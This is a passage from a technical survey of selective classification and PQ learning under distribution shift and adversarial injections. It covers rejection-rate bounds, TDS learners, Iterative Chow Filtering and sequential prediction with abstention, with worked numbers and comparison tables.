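| The same with rejection | 96.8% | 85.2% | 63.4% | 38.4% |
| Best method that sees test images but can't reject | 94.3% | – | 54.1% | – |
| URejectron | 72.1% | 27.4% | 14.5% | 0% |
| TLDR | 97.2% | 12.6% | 73.9% | 20.8% |

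The conference version, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024), adds a larger network. It reaches a robust accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 with 11.1% of images rejected, and 57.9% on the harder CIFAR-100 with 17.1% rejected.

URejectron's result on CIFAR-10 is its best over several thresholds. At that threshold it rejected nothing, and at the others its robust accuracy was near zero. As in the EMNIST test, the comparison provides little evidence about Theorem 5.6, which guarantees nothing at this network size. TLDR's bound also guarantees nothing here, since it is about 830% with d = 25,000 and n = 50,000.

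The rejection rates in the table are shares of images under attack, so they do not measure the rejection rate on P. TLDR's total error of 2.8% on MNIST means that at most 2.8% of the test images were both unaltered and rejected. That figure excludes altered images whose originals TLDR would also have rejected. The rates also seem unstable. In a separate comparison in the 2023 version, Palumbo and colleagues list TLDR as rejecting 58.8% of MNIST images, with a robust accuracy of 96.7%.

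That comparison also indicates that almost all the benefit in these experiments came from rejection. When they kept rejection but trained without the test images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 73.9% to 72.5%, and on MNIST it rose to 97.5%. When they kept the test images but removed rejection, it fell to 51.6% on CIFAR-10 and 90.0% on MNIST. In the bounds, by contrast, access to the test set makes the difference between exponential and linear dependence on a VC dimension.

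### Measurements from 2025

Most practical selective classifiers still use a rejection rule based on training data alone. They compute a confidence score for each point and reject the points with the lowest scores. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested such methods on CIFAR-10 images with five levels of artificial corruption and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection data set whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The paper compared each classifier's accuracy, at each share of test points labelled, with that of an ideal ordering that would accept all correctly labelled points first.

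The gap grew as the corruption worsened. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which describes the same experiments, concludes that under severe corruption abstention no longer picks out the easy inputs, so the classifiers become confident in wrong labels. Rescaling the confidence scores made them match actual accuracy better but didn't close the gap. Averaging several networks helped more, because it changed the order in which the classifier accepts points.

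These findings fit the theory, which gives no guarantee on Q for a rule that ignores the test points. They do not test its bounds, because the corruptions are not worst cases and the accuracy–coverage curves don't show the rejection rate on P. Such a curve shows how a classifier's accuracy on the share of Q it labels changes with the size of that share, but not how much of P it rejects at the same threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) also covers shifted images and compares methods by their risk–coverage curves for CLIP and EVA, two large pretrained image models. Its proposed scores give the best trade-off in these comparisons, but these curves don't show the rejection rate on P either.

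The unreported rejection rate on P can vary widely. Suppose a classifier labels 70% of a shifted test set. If the shift left the distribution of confidence scores unchanged, the same threshold would reject 30% of P. If the shift lowered most scores, the threshold might reject only 5% of P. An experimenter could measure this rate by fixing the threshold and counting rejections among held-out points from P, then report it with the selective error on the shifted set. Counting rejections requires no labels, and measuring the selective error requires labels only for the shifted points that the classifier accepts.

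## Efficient algorithms for particular classes

The guarantees that rest on exact ERM do not cover the image experiments, because those used heuristic methods to train the networks. Exact ERM is intractable even for half-spaces, so researchers have looked since 2021 for learners that avoid it. Some replace ERM with an easier task, and others assume that P has a regular form, such as a Gaussian. Each learner must still be proved to reject few fresh points from P, but unlike the proof for Rejectron, most of these proofs do not count rejection patterns.

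### One-sided noise instead of ERM

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade replace ERM with reliable learning, a notion from 2012 that differs from Rivest and Sloan's reliability. A positive reliable learner receives points with arbitrary labels and a target γ, and outputs a classifier. The classifier's false positive rate, the probability that a point has label 0 and the classifier predicts 1, must be at most γ. Its false negative rate must be at most γ above the lowest false negative rate among members of C that have no false positives. Both limits must hold on the distribution, not just on the sample.

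Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier c on the labelled points from P.
2. Split X into the part where c is 0 and the part where c is 1.
3. In the first part, give every point from Q the label 1 and let the points from P keep their true labels, which are nearly all 0. Run the reliable learner on this data, and reject every point in the part that its output labels 1.
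4. Repeat step 3 on the remaining points until a round catches few points from Q. Treat the second part in the same way, with 0 and 1 exchanged.

In the first part, c errs exactly where f is 1, so using f as a rejection rule would reject every error. f also has no false positives on the artificial data, because the P points are labeled by f and every Q point has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore reject nearly as many Q points as f would. As in Rejectron, if errors are frequent, a round rejects many test points, which limits the number of rounds.

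Suppose the data is an equal mix of P and Q, c has an error rate of at most ε/2 on P, and γ = ε²/16. If a round catches less than ε/4 of Q, the learner discards its result and leaves that part. The learner therefore keeps the results of at most 4/ε rounds, and the selective error on Q is below ε. Each round rejects at most 2γ of P through false positives, and the only other P points rejected are those c gets wrong. The rejection rate on P is therefore at most (4/ε) × 2γ + ε/2 = ε. For ε = 10%, this allows 40 rounds, each with a false positive rate of at most 0.0625%.

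The bound on fresh points from P follows from the definition of reliable learning. If the reliable learner returns members of C, a VC count over C is enough to bound its false positives, and Slice-and-Dice needs no separate count for S.

Kalai and Kanade use four points in the plane to explain why the learner must split X first. Let C contain the half-planes whose boundary passes through the origin. P is uniform on two opposite points, u and −u, and Q is uniform on u, −u, v and −v. The labels of u and −u do not determine those of v and −v, so the learner should reject v and −v. But a half-plane in C gives opposite points opposite labels, so none can separate v and −v from u and −u. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a half-plane in C can separate the two.

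The reduction also works in reverse, since a PQ learner yields a reliable learner. Together with evidence from two classes, this suggests that PQ learning lies strictly between PAC learning and agnostic learning, which allows arbitrary label noise.

Parity functions label a list of k yes/no features 1 if an odd number of the features on a hidden sublist are present. The version-space strategy PQ-learns them efficiently, although no efficient algorithm is known for learning them from noisy labels, and several cryptographic systems rely on that difficulty. The strategy predicts only when the training labels determine f(x), so it makes no errors for any Q. The labels determine f(x) if and only if x is a sum of training points modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination can check quickly. Among n + 1 points, at most k are not sums of the others, so by the earlier symmetry argument the expected rejection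 rate on P is at most k/(n + 1). With 100 features and 9,999 training points, this bound is 1%.

Conjunctions require every feature on a list to be present or absent as specified. They are easy to PAC-learn, but an efficient PQ learner for them could also be used to PAC-learn DNF formulas efficiently, which is a long-standing open problem. A DNF formula labels a point 1 if it satisfies at least one of s conjunctions. On data labeled by the formula, none of these conjunctions has false positives, and at least one covers at least 1/s of the positives. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a rule that does nearly as well. Repeating this about s ln(1/ε) times, each time on the positives not yet covered, would leave only a fraction ε of all positives uncovered.

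### Refusing the whole test distribution

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the test distribution as a whole. A TDS learner receives labelled points from P and unlabelled points from Q, and either rejects Q or returns a classifier that labels every point. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

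- Soundness: if it returns a classifier, the error rate on Q is at most ε.
- Completeness: if Q = P, it returns a classifier.

If half of a hospital's scans come from patients with a new disease, a TDS learner may return no classifier, but a PQ learner with a low rejection rate on P would still label most of the ordinary scans.

One general method compares moments, the averages of products of coordinates such as x₁²x₃. The learner refuses to predict if the low-degree moments of the test sample differ from those of P. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and outputs its sign. The method requires every f in C to lie between two low-degree polynomials, p_down ≤ f ≤ p_up, whose squared difference has a small average under P. This squared difference is itself a polynomial, so if enough moments match, its average is nearly the same under Q. Polynomials that approximate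 f well under P then also do so under Q.

The learner accepts if the sample moments are close to those of P. When Q = P, this holds with high probability, which gives completeness. The learner has no set S, so there are no rejection patterns to count.

The table lists the classes that Klivans and colleagues (2023) cover, for inputs with k coordinates. Õ hides logarithmic factors. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex sets. "Isotropic" means that the coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. In the rows with noisy labels, the error limit is O(λ) + ε, where λ is the lowest combined error on P and Q of any member of C.

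| Class | P | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the origin | Isotropic log-concave | Noisy | Polynomial in k/ε |
| Half-spaces | Gaussian | Realizable | k^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Half-spaces | Gaussian or uniform on {−1, 1}^k | Noisy | k^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of j half-spaces | Gaussian or uniform on {−1, 1}^k | Noisy | k^Õ(j⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform on {−1, 1}^k | Noisy | k^O(log(s/ε)) |
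| Formulas of size s and constant depth | Uniform on {−1, 1}^k | Noisy | k to a power of order √s, times a power of log(s/ε) |

The algorithm in the second row does better than moment matching alone. If the training labels include both 0 and 1, the learner can locate the half-space very accurately. It can then test the sample as a whole by checking that few test points fall in the disagreement region, where the half-space's position is still in doubt. On its own, this check would need exponentially many examples for half-spaces that give nearly all of P the same label. For those, moments of degree about log(1/ε) are enough to certify that nearly all of Q has that label too.

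Some problems remain hard even when the learner may refuse all the test points at once. For convex sets under a Gaussian P, ordinary learning takes time exponential in about √k for fixed ε, but every TDS learner needs time exponential in k.

A PQ learner also yields a TDS learner, which refuses if S excludes too many fresh points from Q. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) extended this to tolerant TDS learners, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most a chosen θ, not only when it is zero. If the PQ learner has selective error at most a and rejection rate at most r, the resulting tolerant learner has error at most a + r + θ + ε. The extra check takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² test points.

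### From refusing distributions to rejecting points

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues showed how to convert any TDS learner A that works for every P into a PQ learner that calls A a polynomial number of times. If A accepts, the PQ learner can use A's classifier and reject no points. The difficult case is when A refuses, because a refusal does not identify the unusual points.

Suppose A reads m test points. It rarely refuses when they all come from P, so if it refuses more often when they come from Q, it distinguishes the two kinds of sample. If we replace the P points with Q points one at a time, A's probability of accepting falls by at least a constant over the m replacements, so some single replacement lowers it by at least that constant divided by m. Fixing the other m − 1 points at suitable values turns A into a test of one point that accepts P points slightly more often than Q points.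 In the proof, the difference is at least 1/(1,000m), or one in ten million for m = 10,000.

Boosting methods combine many weak tests into a strong one, but the usual ones, such as AdaBoost, fail here because they reweight P and Q between rounds. If A accepts a reweighted Q, it returns a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted Q but may be poor on the original Q. It also returns no new test, so the boosting cannot continue.

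Klivans and colleagues instead adapt martingale boosting, which Long and Servedio introduced in 2005. Each point moves down a triangular grid of nodes, with a weak test at each node sending it left or right. On average, points from P move slightly further right than points from Q. After T levels, this gap is of order T/m, while random fluctuations are of order √T, so T must be of order m² log(1/ε) for the gap to exceed the fluctuations reliably. At each node, the learner uses P and Q restricted to the points that reach it, and it stops splitting in three cases.

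- P or Q rarely reaches the node. The learner rejects the points there if P is the rare one, and otherwise accepts them with an arbitrary label.
- A nearly always accepts the restricted distributions. The learner accepts the points there and labels them by a majority vote over several of A's classifiers.
- The node is on the last level. The learner rejects points on the left half of the level and accepts those on the right.

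A's classifiers now apply only where A accepted, so their errors on Q stay low. Adding the bounds in the proof gives a selective error of at most 6ε on Q and a rejection rate of at most 2ε on P.

The rejection bound does not use the VC dimension. A VC count would be awkward because S contains A's code and random choices, and A could be any program. Instead, once the tests above a node are fixed, the learner draws new points from P and estimates the fraction that reach the node. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound limit the error of these estimates across all nodes. The learner rejects a node above the last level only if its estimated probability under P is below 3ε/(4T(T + 1)), so the rejected nodes above that level together hold at most ε of P's probability. For the last level, the paper's Lemma 10, implicit in Long and Servedio's work, shows that at most another ε ends up on the left.

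The reduction is extremely slow. With m = 10,000, T is at least of order 100 million. For noisy labels, the stated running time is about m⁶ = 10²⁴ times that of A, before constants and logarithmic factors. The reduction is mainly useful for transferring hardness results. If learning DNF formulas is hard, then PQ learning is hard for conjunctions, and the reduction implies that TDS learning is also hard for them when P is arbitrary. For half-spaces, TDS learning to accuracy ε is at least as hard as PAC-learning an intersection of about 1/ε half-spaces, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known even for an intersection of two.

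### Noisy labels and the ratio λ/r

For noisy labels, Klivans and colleagues add one rule. Let r be the rejection rate the user will tolerate. The learner rejects the points in any node whose estimated probability under P is at most r times its probability under Q. These nodes have total probability at most 1 under Q, so their total probability under P is at most about r.

At every other node, Q is less than 1/r times as likely as P. Errors on P that even the best member of C makes can therefore grow by at most a factor of 1/r when we weight them by Q. If A's error is at most a constant times λ plus ε, the PQ learner has a selective error of order λ/r + ε and a rejection rate of order r + ε. (The printed proof pairs two of its weights with the wrong distributions, but the bound holds after swapping them.)

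This rule resembles the earlier learner that knows both distributions, but it needs the ratio of P to Q only at a polynomial number of nodes, where samples are enough to estimate it. The √η barrier still applies, since r and λ/r cannot both be much smaller than √λ. The advantage over Rejectron's noisy version, which needs the exact minimum, is that A may return a classifier outside C whose error is only within a constant factor of the best.

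### Half-spaces when the learner can ask for labels

Label queries avoid the computational hardness of PQ-learning half-spaces. Klivans and colleagues let the learner, before it sees the test set, ask for the true label of any point. It then PQ-learns half-spaces in polynomial time for all P and Q and makes no errors on the points it accepts. Without queries, a zero-error learner had to reject every unseen point on the two arcs from the discussion of version spaces.

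A half-space through the origin is defined by a unit normal vector w, and its two sides are labeled +1 and −1. The learner queries Gaussian points, multiplies each by its label, and averages the results. This average points approximately along w. If the average lies within g/3 of w, the label of a unit vector x is certain whenever the inner product of x with the average is at least 2g/3 in absolute value. The learner accepts these points, which include every unit vector at least g from the true boundary.

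Many training points may lie closer to the boundary than that, so the learner spreads the points out with a Forster transform, a linear change of coordinates followed by rescaling to length 1. In each round, at least a fraction 1/(4k) of the remaining training points become certain. After about 4k ln(2/ε) rounds, or 212 for k = 10 and ε = 1%, at most a fraction ε/2 of the training sample is left.

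As in Rejectron, the bound on rejections of fresh points from P comes from a VC argument over S. Each round's rule combines a subspace, a half-space and a quadratic inequality, so its VC dimension is of order k². Lemma 19 of the paper shows that T rounds together have a VC dimension of order Tk² log(kT). It then applies uniform convergence, with a sample size proportional to 1/ε², to go from a rejection rate of ε/2 on the sample to ε on P. The relative-deviation bound we used for noisy labels would need a sample size of only order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, because the rejection rate on the sample is already small.

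### Iterative Chow Filtering

When P has a known form, a PQ learner can be efficient without queries. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* gave the first such learners, using polynomials that bound f from above and below and whose squared gap has a small average under P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) requires only that the gap itself have a small average. This lowers the best known degree of such polynomials for constant-depth circuits from a power of the circuit's size s to a power of log s.

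P must also be hypercontractive, meaning that the high moments of a polynomial under P cannot be too large compared with its average absolute value. Gaussians, all log-concave distributions and product distributions on {−1, 1}^k satisfy this.

The learner first uses polynomial regression to fit the polynomial of degree ℓ with the smallest average absolute error on the training labels, and converts it to a 0/1 classifier h. It must then find a set S on which h's low error under P also holds under Q.

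The probability under Q that a point is accepted with h = 1 and f = 0 is the average of h(1 − f) over the accepted part, which is at most the average of h(1 − p_down) over the same part. Suppose S keeps this second average below 1/r times the average of h(1 − p_down) under P. The average under P is at most the false positive rate of h on P plus the small gap between the polynomials. The same argument with 1 − h and p_up covers the points where h = 0 and f = 1. So the selective error on Q is at most err_P(h)/r plus a small term, and in the realizable setting more training data can make the error as small as we like.

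An earlier method for TDS learning required the averages under P and Q to match, which is too strict for a PQ learner. For example, let P be uniform on [−1, 1], let Q be uniform on [0, 1], and let h be 1 on [0, 1] and 0 below. A low rejection rate on P requires the accepted set S to contain nearly all of [0, 1], so h averages nearly 1 on the accepted part of Q but 1/2 on P. Allowing the ratio of the two averages to be as large as 1/r permits this difference.

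The filter builds S in four steps.

1. Reject every point at which some polynomial from a fixed, bounded family exceeds a large cut-off B.
2. Search for a polynomial p whose product with h, or with 1 − h, has a small average size on the P sample but a larger average over the accepted test points. If none exists, stop.
3. Find a cut-off τ such that the share of test points that are accepted and have h|p| > τ is at least 1/r times the corresponding share of the P sample, plus a margin Δ. Use 1 − h instead of h if step 2 did.
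4. Reject every point above τ and return to step 2.

A suitable τ exists because the average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under the curve showing how often that quantity exceeds each τ. If the test curve were too low at every τ, the average in step 2 would also be too low. Each round removes at least a fraction Δ of the test set, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds.

### Moments for the first cut, VC dimension for the others

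Two arguments extend the rejection bound to fresh points from P. The argument for step 1 uses a moment condition, Lemma E.2. With enough data, every polynomial whose mean square is at most 2β on the sample has a mean square of at most 4β under P. For x drawn from P, the largest squared value that any such polynomial attains at x has a mean of at most 4β(k + 1)^ℓ, because each polynomial has at most (k + 1)^ℓ coefficients. By Markov's inequality, this value rarely exceeds B², so step 1 rejects few points from P.

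The bound for the later cuts also uses a VC argument, but over single cuts instead of whole sets S. By Lemma E.4, the family of possible cuts has VC dimension of order (k + 1)^ℓ ℓ log k. With a large enough sample from P, the sample rate of every cut is therefore within rΔ of its true rate on P. Step 3 requires the sample rate to be at least rΔ below r times the share of test points removed, so the true rate is at most r times that share. For example, a cut that removes 3% of the test set removes at most 3r% of P. The cuts remove different test points, so together they reject at most a fraction r of P, however many rounds there are. Including step 1, the total is at most (1 + ε)r.

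This rejection bound does not grow with the number of cuts, whereas Rejectron's grows with every comparison classifier. The number of cuts does matter for errors on future Q points, where the proof uses the VC dimension of whole sets S.

The filter also rejects less when the shift is small. If the total variation distance between P and Q is 5% and r = 10%, the rejection rate on P is at most about 0.6%.

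With noisy labels, let η be an upper bound on the error on P of the classifier in C with the lowest combined error, and let η′ be that classifier's error on Q. The selective error is then at most 2η/r + η′ + ε. Setting r = √(2η) makes the sum of r and this bound equal to 2√(2η) + η′ + ε, which matches our bound for Rejectron with unlimited data.

### Running times

The table compares PQ learners for constant ε and r in the realizable setting. A polynomial threshold function labels x by the sign of a polynomial.

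| Class | P | Earlier best | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-2 polynomial thresholds | Uniform on {−1, 1}^k | 2^O(k) | Polynomial in k |
| Constant-degree polynomial thresholds | Gaussian | Exponential in a power of k | Polynomial in k |
| Functions of a constant number of half-spaces | Isotropic log-concave | None | Polynomial in k |
| DNF formulas with s conjunctions | Uniform on {−1, 1}^k | k^Õ(√s) | k^O(log² s) |
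| Circuits of size s and constant depth | Uniform on {−1, 1}^k | k to a power of order √s, up to logarithms, for formulas only | k to a power of log s |

The last row fills a gap that Klivans and colleagues mention. They cite constant-depth circuits under a uniform P as a case that has an efficient TDS learner but no known efficient PQ learner. Their reduction doesn't apply because a uniform or Gaussian P loses that form when restricted to the points at one node.

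The running time is polynomial in k, but the exponent depends heavily on ε and r. For one half-space under a Gaussian P, the degree ℓ is of order 1/(εr)², up to logarithms. With ε and r both at 10%, 1/(εr)² is 10,000, and the exponent of k in the running time is at least that large. The filter itself also takes a lot of computation. Even with ten coordinates, degree 2 and the smallest constants that the theorem allows, Δ is so small that the limit on rounds is about 10¹⁴.

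The guarantee also depends on P having the assumed form, which photographs or messages are unlikely to have.

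## Abstaining on points that arrive one at a time

The learners described so far train on a sample drawn entirely from P and see a batch of test points before rejecting any. Some systems can do neither. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of a processor that guesses which way a branch in a program will go. It either starts executing that side at once or waits until it has evaluated the condition. It can't collect a batch before deciding, and an attacker may have supplied some of the inputs it learned from.

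*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model for such cases. We now write T for the number of rounds. An adversary first fixes P and a true function f in C, and then each round has three steps.

1. The adversary decides whether to insert a point. If so, it may choose any point of X. If not, the round's point is a fresh draw from P, which the adversary has not seen when it decides.
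2. The learner sees the point and answers 0, 1 or "abstain".
3. The learner sees the correct label, but never finds out whether the adversary inserted the point.

We call the draws from P ordinary points. The learner's error is the number of mistakes it makes on all points plus the number of times it abstains on ordinary points. Abstaining on an inserted point does not add to the error, so the model needs no limit on the number of insertions.

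Without abstention, an adversary can force frequent mistakes even for thresholds on [0, 1]. If it picks the threshold at random and always inserts the midpoint of the interval that may still contain the threshold, every prediction is wrong with probability 1/2. The version-space strategy, which abstains whenever consistent classifiers disagree, makes no mistakes. By the earlier symmetry argument, it abstains on the i-th ordinary point with probability at most 2/i. For T = 100,000, these bounds add up to about 24, which limits the expected number of abstentions on ordinary points. Insertions can't raise this limit, because correctly labelled points only shrink the version space. For any class with a finite star number s, this expected number is of order s ln T.

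For intervals, whose star number is infinite, the version-space strategy may abstain on every ordinary point. Unlike a PQ learner, the learner here can avoid this by predicting 0 until it sees a label of 1, which makes at most one mistake, and only then following the strategy. That label removes enough uncertainty to justify the mistake, because the learner then abstains on the i-th ordinary point with probability at most 4/i, which adds up to at most about 48 expected abstentions in 100,000 rounds.

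### Shattering random points

Goel and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty with shattering probabilities. For a version space V, let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k independent draws from P. ρ_1(V) is the probability of the disagreement region, and ρ_k(V) is zero for every k above the VC dimension d. The learner can compute these probabilities only if it is given P, so we assume for now that it is.

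A simpler method that uses P fails on inserted points. It lists finitely many classifiers that approximate every member of C under P, and predicts by majority vote among those that have made no mistakes. The approximation is good only on points from P, so every classifier on the list can be wrong on an inserted point.

When a point x arrives, let V₀ and V₁ be the members of V that label it 0 and 1. Take any k points A. If V₀ or V₁ shatters A, so does V. If both do, V also shatters A together with x. We used the same step to prove Sauer's lemma. Averaging over random A gives

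ρ_k(V₀) + ρ_k(V₁) ≤ ρ_k(V) + σ_k(V, x),

where σ_k(V, x) is the probability that V shatters x together with k draws from P. If x is itself a draw from P, the mean of σ_k(V, x) is ρ_{k+1}(V).

The algorithm of Goel and colleagues works through one level k at a time, starting with k = d. It abstains if ρ_k(V₀) and ρ_k(V₁) are both at least 0.6 ρ_k(V). Otherwise it predicts the label that leaves the larger ρ_k. Once ρ_k(V) is at most T^(−k), the algorithm moves to level k − 1. After level 1, it follows the version-space strategy.

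Each mistake reduces ρ_k(V) to the smaller of the two values, which is below 0.6 times its previous value. Since ρ_k starts at 1 or less, about 2k ln T mistakes bring it down to T^(−k). Adding up the levels gives on the order of d² ln T mistakes.

If the learner abstains, the inequality implies that σ_k(V, x) is at least 0.2 ρ_k(V). For an ordinary point, the probability of this is at most 5ρ_{k+1}(V)/ρ_k(V) by Markov's inequality. At level k, ρ_{k+1}(V) is at most T^(−k−1) and ρ_k(V) is above T^(−k), so the probability is at most 5/T. The learner therefore abstains on at most five ordinary points per level on average, and on at most 6d in all.

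For one-point functions under a uniform P, the version-space strategy abstained on every unseen point, but this learner never abstains before it has seen a positive. Labelling a new point 1 leaves a single classifier, so ρ_1(V₁) = 0, while labelling it 0 keeps ρ_1(V₀) at 1. The learner therefore predicts 0, and it makes at most one mistake.

### One potential for all levels

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with d instead of d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this by combining the levels into one quantity,

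Θ(V) = ρ_0(V) + βρ_1(V) + β²ρ_2(V) + … + β^d ρ_d(V),

where β is a positive number and ρ_0(V) is 1 as long as V is not empty. The learner abstains if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) both exceed ¾Θ(V), and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value.

Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d, and each mistake multiplies it by at most 3/4. It never falls below 1, because f stays in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3), whatever the adversary does.

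To bound the number of abstentions, we multiply the inequality for each k by β^k and add. If the learner abstains, the sum of the terms β^k σ_k(V, x) exceeds Θ(V)/2. For an ordinary x, the mean of this sum is ρ_1(V) + βρ_2(V) + … + β^(d−1)ρ_d(V), which is at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on an ordinary point with probability at most 2/β, so it abstains on at most 2T/β ordinary points on average.

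Setting β = T gives an expected two abstentions on ordinary points. For d = 10 and T = 100,000, there are at most 400 mistakes. The level-by-level method gives bounds of about 1,250 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

In both proofs, V determines the region of abstention before the next ordinary point is drawn, and that point is independent of V. A bound for one fixed region is therefore enough, even against an adversary who adapts to everything that has happened. We do not need to count rejection patterns, as we did for Rejectron, whose S depended on the training sample. The VC dimension matters only because shattering probabilities are zero above level d.

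However, knowing P exactly is a strong assumption. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the shattering probabilities directly would take T^O(d) samples.

### VC dimension 1 without knowledge of P

A learner that doesn't know P has only a mixed record of ordinary and inserted points, and in this model it isn't told after an abstention whether the point was ordinary. If it were told, it could abstain until it had n ordinary points and estimate P from them, with n abstentions counted against it.

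Goel and colleagues solve the case d = 1 with a theorem of Shai Ben-David. If we flip the labels of all points where a suitable reference classifier equals 1, we can arrange X as a tree in which each classifier assigns 1 to the points on some path from the root and 0 to all others. Let u be the deepest point labelled 1 so far. When an undecided point x arrives below u, the learner counts the earlier points that lie below u but not below x. It predicts 0 if there are at least α such points and abstains otherwise.

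If the label of x turns out to be 1, x becomes the new deepest positive. None of the counted points lies below x, so the learner never counts them again. Each mistake therefore removes at least α points from later counts, so there can be at most T/α mistakes.

To bound the abstentions, Goel and colleagues call an ordinary point attackable if some set of insertions would make the learner abstain on it. Among any i ordinary points, only about α are attackable. The i-th ordinary point is equally likely to be any of these i points, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most about α/i, and on about α ln T ordinary points in total. With α = √(T/ln T), the number of mistakes and the number of abstentions on ordinary points are both of order √(T ln T). Ignoring small constants, this is about 1,070 of each for T = 100,000, whereas a learner that knows P makes at most 40 mistakes and abstains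 on two ordinary points on average. A similar rule for rectangles with p coordinates has an error of order p√(T ln T).

Edelman and Goel showed that most of this difference is unavoidable. Their example is a tree in which every node has about √T children, and f follows a random path. The rounds form about √T blocks of √T rounds each. In each block the points are random children of one node on the path, and the next block moves one level deeper. The adversary leaves one randomly chosen block ordinary and inserts the points in all the others.

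The learner can't tell from the labelled points which block is ordinary, so an abstention hits an ordinary point with probability about 1/√T. Until the positive child has appeared, predicting 0 on a new child is wrong with about the same probability. Either choice adds about 1/√T to the expected loss in each such round, and the total is of order √T. A learner given P could identify the ordinary block and abstain in the others without penalty.

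### All classes of finite VC dimension

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when P is unknown. It holds against oblivious adversaries, who fix their insertions in advance. For any α from 0 to 1/3, the number of mistakes is at most on the order of T^(3α), and the number of abstentions on ordinary points is at most on the order of d²T^(1−α), up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1/4, mistakes and abstentions together are at most on the order of d²T^(3/4), again up to logarithmic factors.

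The AbstainBoost algorithm guesses which points are ordinary by running a separate learner for every sufficiently small set of rounds and every labelling of those rounds. Each learner treats its set as a clean sample and uses it to estimate shattering probabilities. One of these learners has the right set and makes few mistakes. AbstainBoost follows the learners' majority votes, ignoring each learner's early predictions and all learners that have made too many mistakes. The number of learners is enormous, but the error depends on it only through its logarithm.

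The bound is weak at ordinary sample sizes. With d = 10, d²T^(3/4) is smaller than T only when T exceeds 100 million, even ignoring the logarithms. The proof also divides the clean sample into blocks of at least 2,000d² points, or 200,000 for d = 10.

Later in 2026, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the total to order √(dT), again for oblivious adversaries, and did so without guessing. They call a set U of past points shattered if its labels could take any values while all other labels in the record stay fixed. Each shattered set U contributes a weight of β^|U|, and the learner applies the three-quarters rule to the sum of these weights. Estimating ρ_k by the share of sets that are shattered would be unsafe, because an adversary can insert many copies of one point. Each copy fixes the label of the others, so the share of single points that are shattered drops towards zero although the version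 space is unchanged.

A new labelled point multiplies the total by at most 1 + β, because every shattered set that includes the new point is still shattered when that point is removed. A mistake reduces the total to at most three quarters of its previous value. The total never falls below 1, the weight of the empty set, so the number of mistakes is at most about 3.5βT.

To bound the number of abstentions, we imagine moving one point of the record to the end. If the learner would then abstain on it, the shattered sets that contain it must hold at least about β/2 of the total weight. Each shattered set has at most d points, so only about 2d/β points can meet this condition. The ordinary points are equally likely to have arrived in any order, so the learner abstains on the i-th one with probability at most about 2d/(βi). Summing over i gives at most order (d/β) ln T expected abstentions. Giving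 older points more weight removes the logarithm, and setting β = √(d/T) then makes both kinds of error of order √(dT).

For d = 10, T = 100,000 and β = 2%, the explicit bounds for the version without age weights are about 6,400 mistakes and 5,900 abstentions, which together make up 12% of all rounds. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that some class of VC dimension d forces an expected total of mistakes and abstentions of at least √(dT)/1024. This lower bound is about one in the example, but it depends on d and T in the same way as the upper bound.

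Dividing √(dT) by the T rounds gives an error rate of √(d/T), the same order as the √(d/n) of PQ learning. If the learner knows P, the sequential rate falls to (d ln T)/T. In PQ learning, the lower bound of order √(d/n) holds even for a learner that knows both distributions, because the learner never sees a label from Q. In the sequential setting, a mistake on an inserted point reveals its label, so the adversary gains nothing by inserting the same point again.

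### Adversaries who adapt

Reordering the ordinary points is valid only if the insertions would stay the same if the order changed. An adaptive adversary chooses insertions in response to earlier ordinary points, so the argument fails. AbstainBoost has a related problem, since an adaptive adversary can choose insertions that make a learner's estimates wrong for exactly the version spaces the learner reaches.

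Yu and Blanchard deal with this by requiring accurate estimates for all version spaces that the learner could reach. A learner that updates V only after mistakes reaches only version spaces defined by a limited number ℓ of labelled points. The class has ℓ-reduction dimension D if, on any n ≥ D points, these version spaces produce at most n^D different collections of labellings. This bound is polynomial in n, like the bound Sauer's lemma gives on the number of labellings. For half-spaces in p dimensions, D is of order p²ℓ. When D is finite, they obtain nearly the same dependence on T as before. For half-spaces, the total is of order p^4.67 T^(3/4), up to logarithms.

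In concurrent work, Edelman and Goel used the inference dimension, a measure from active learning of how many labelled examples it takes to determine the label of another. If this dimension is k, the total error is of order T^(1−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. For half-planes, they get T^(2/3) using a weaker measure they call certificate dimension.

The table compares the results, with logarithmic factors left out where P is unknown.

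| P | Adversary | Class | Mistakes | Abstentions on ordinary points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | VC dimension d | d² log T | d | Goel and colleagues |
| Known | Adaptive | VC dimension d | d log T | At most 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Adaptive | VC dimension 1 | √T | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | Oblivious | VC dimension d | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
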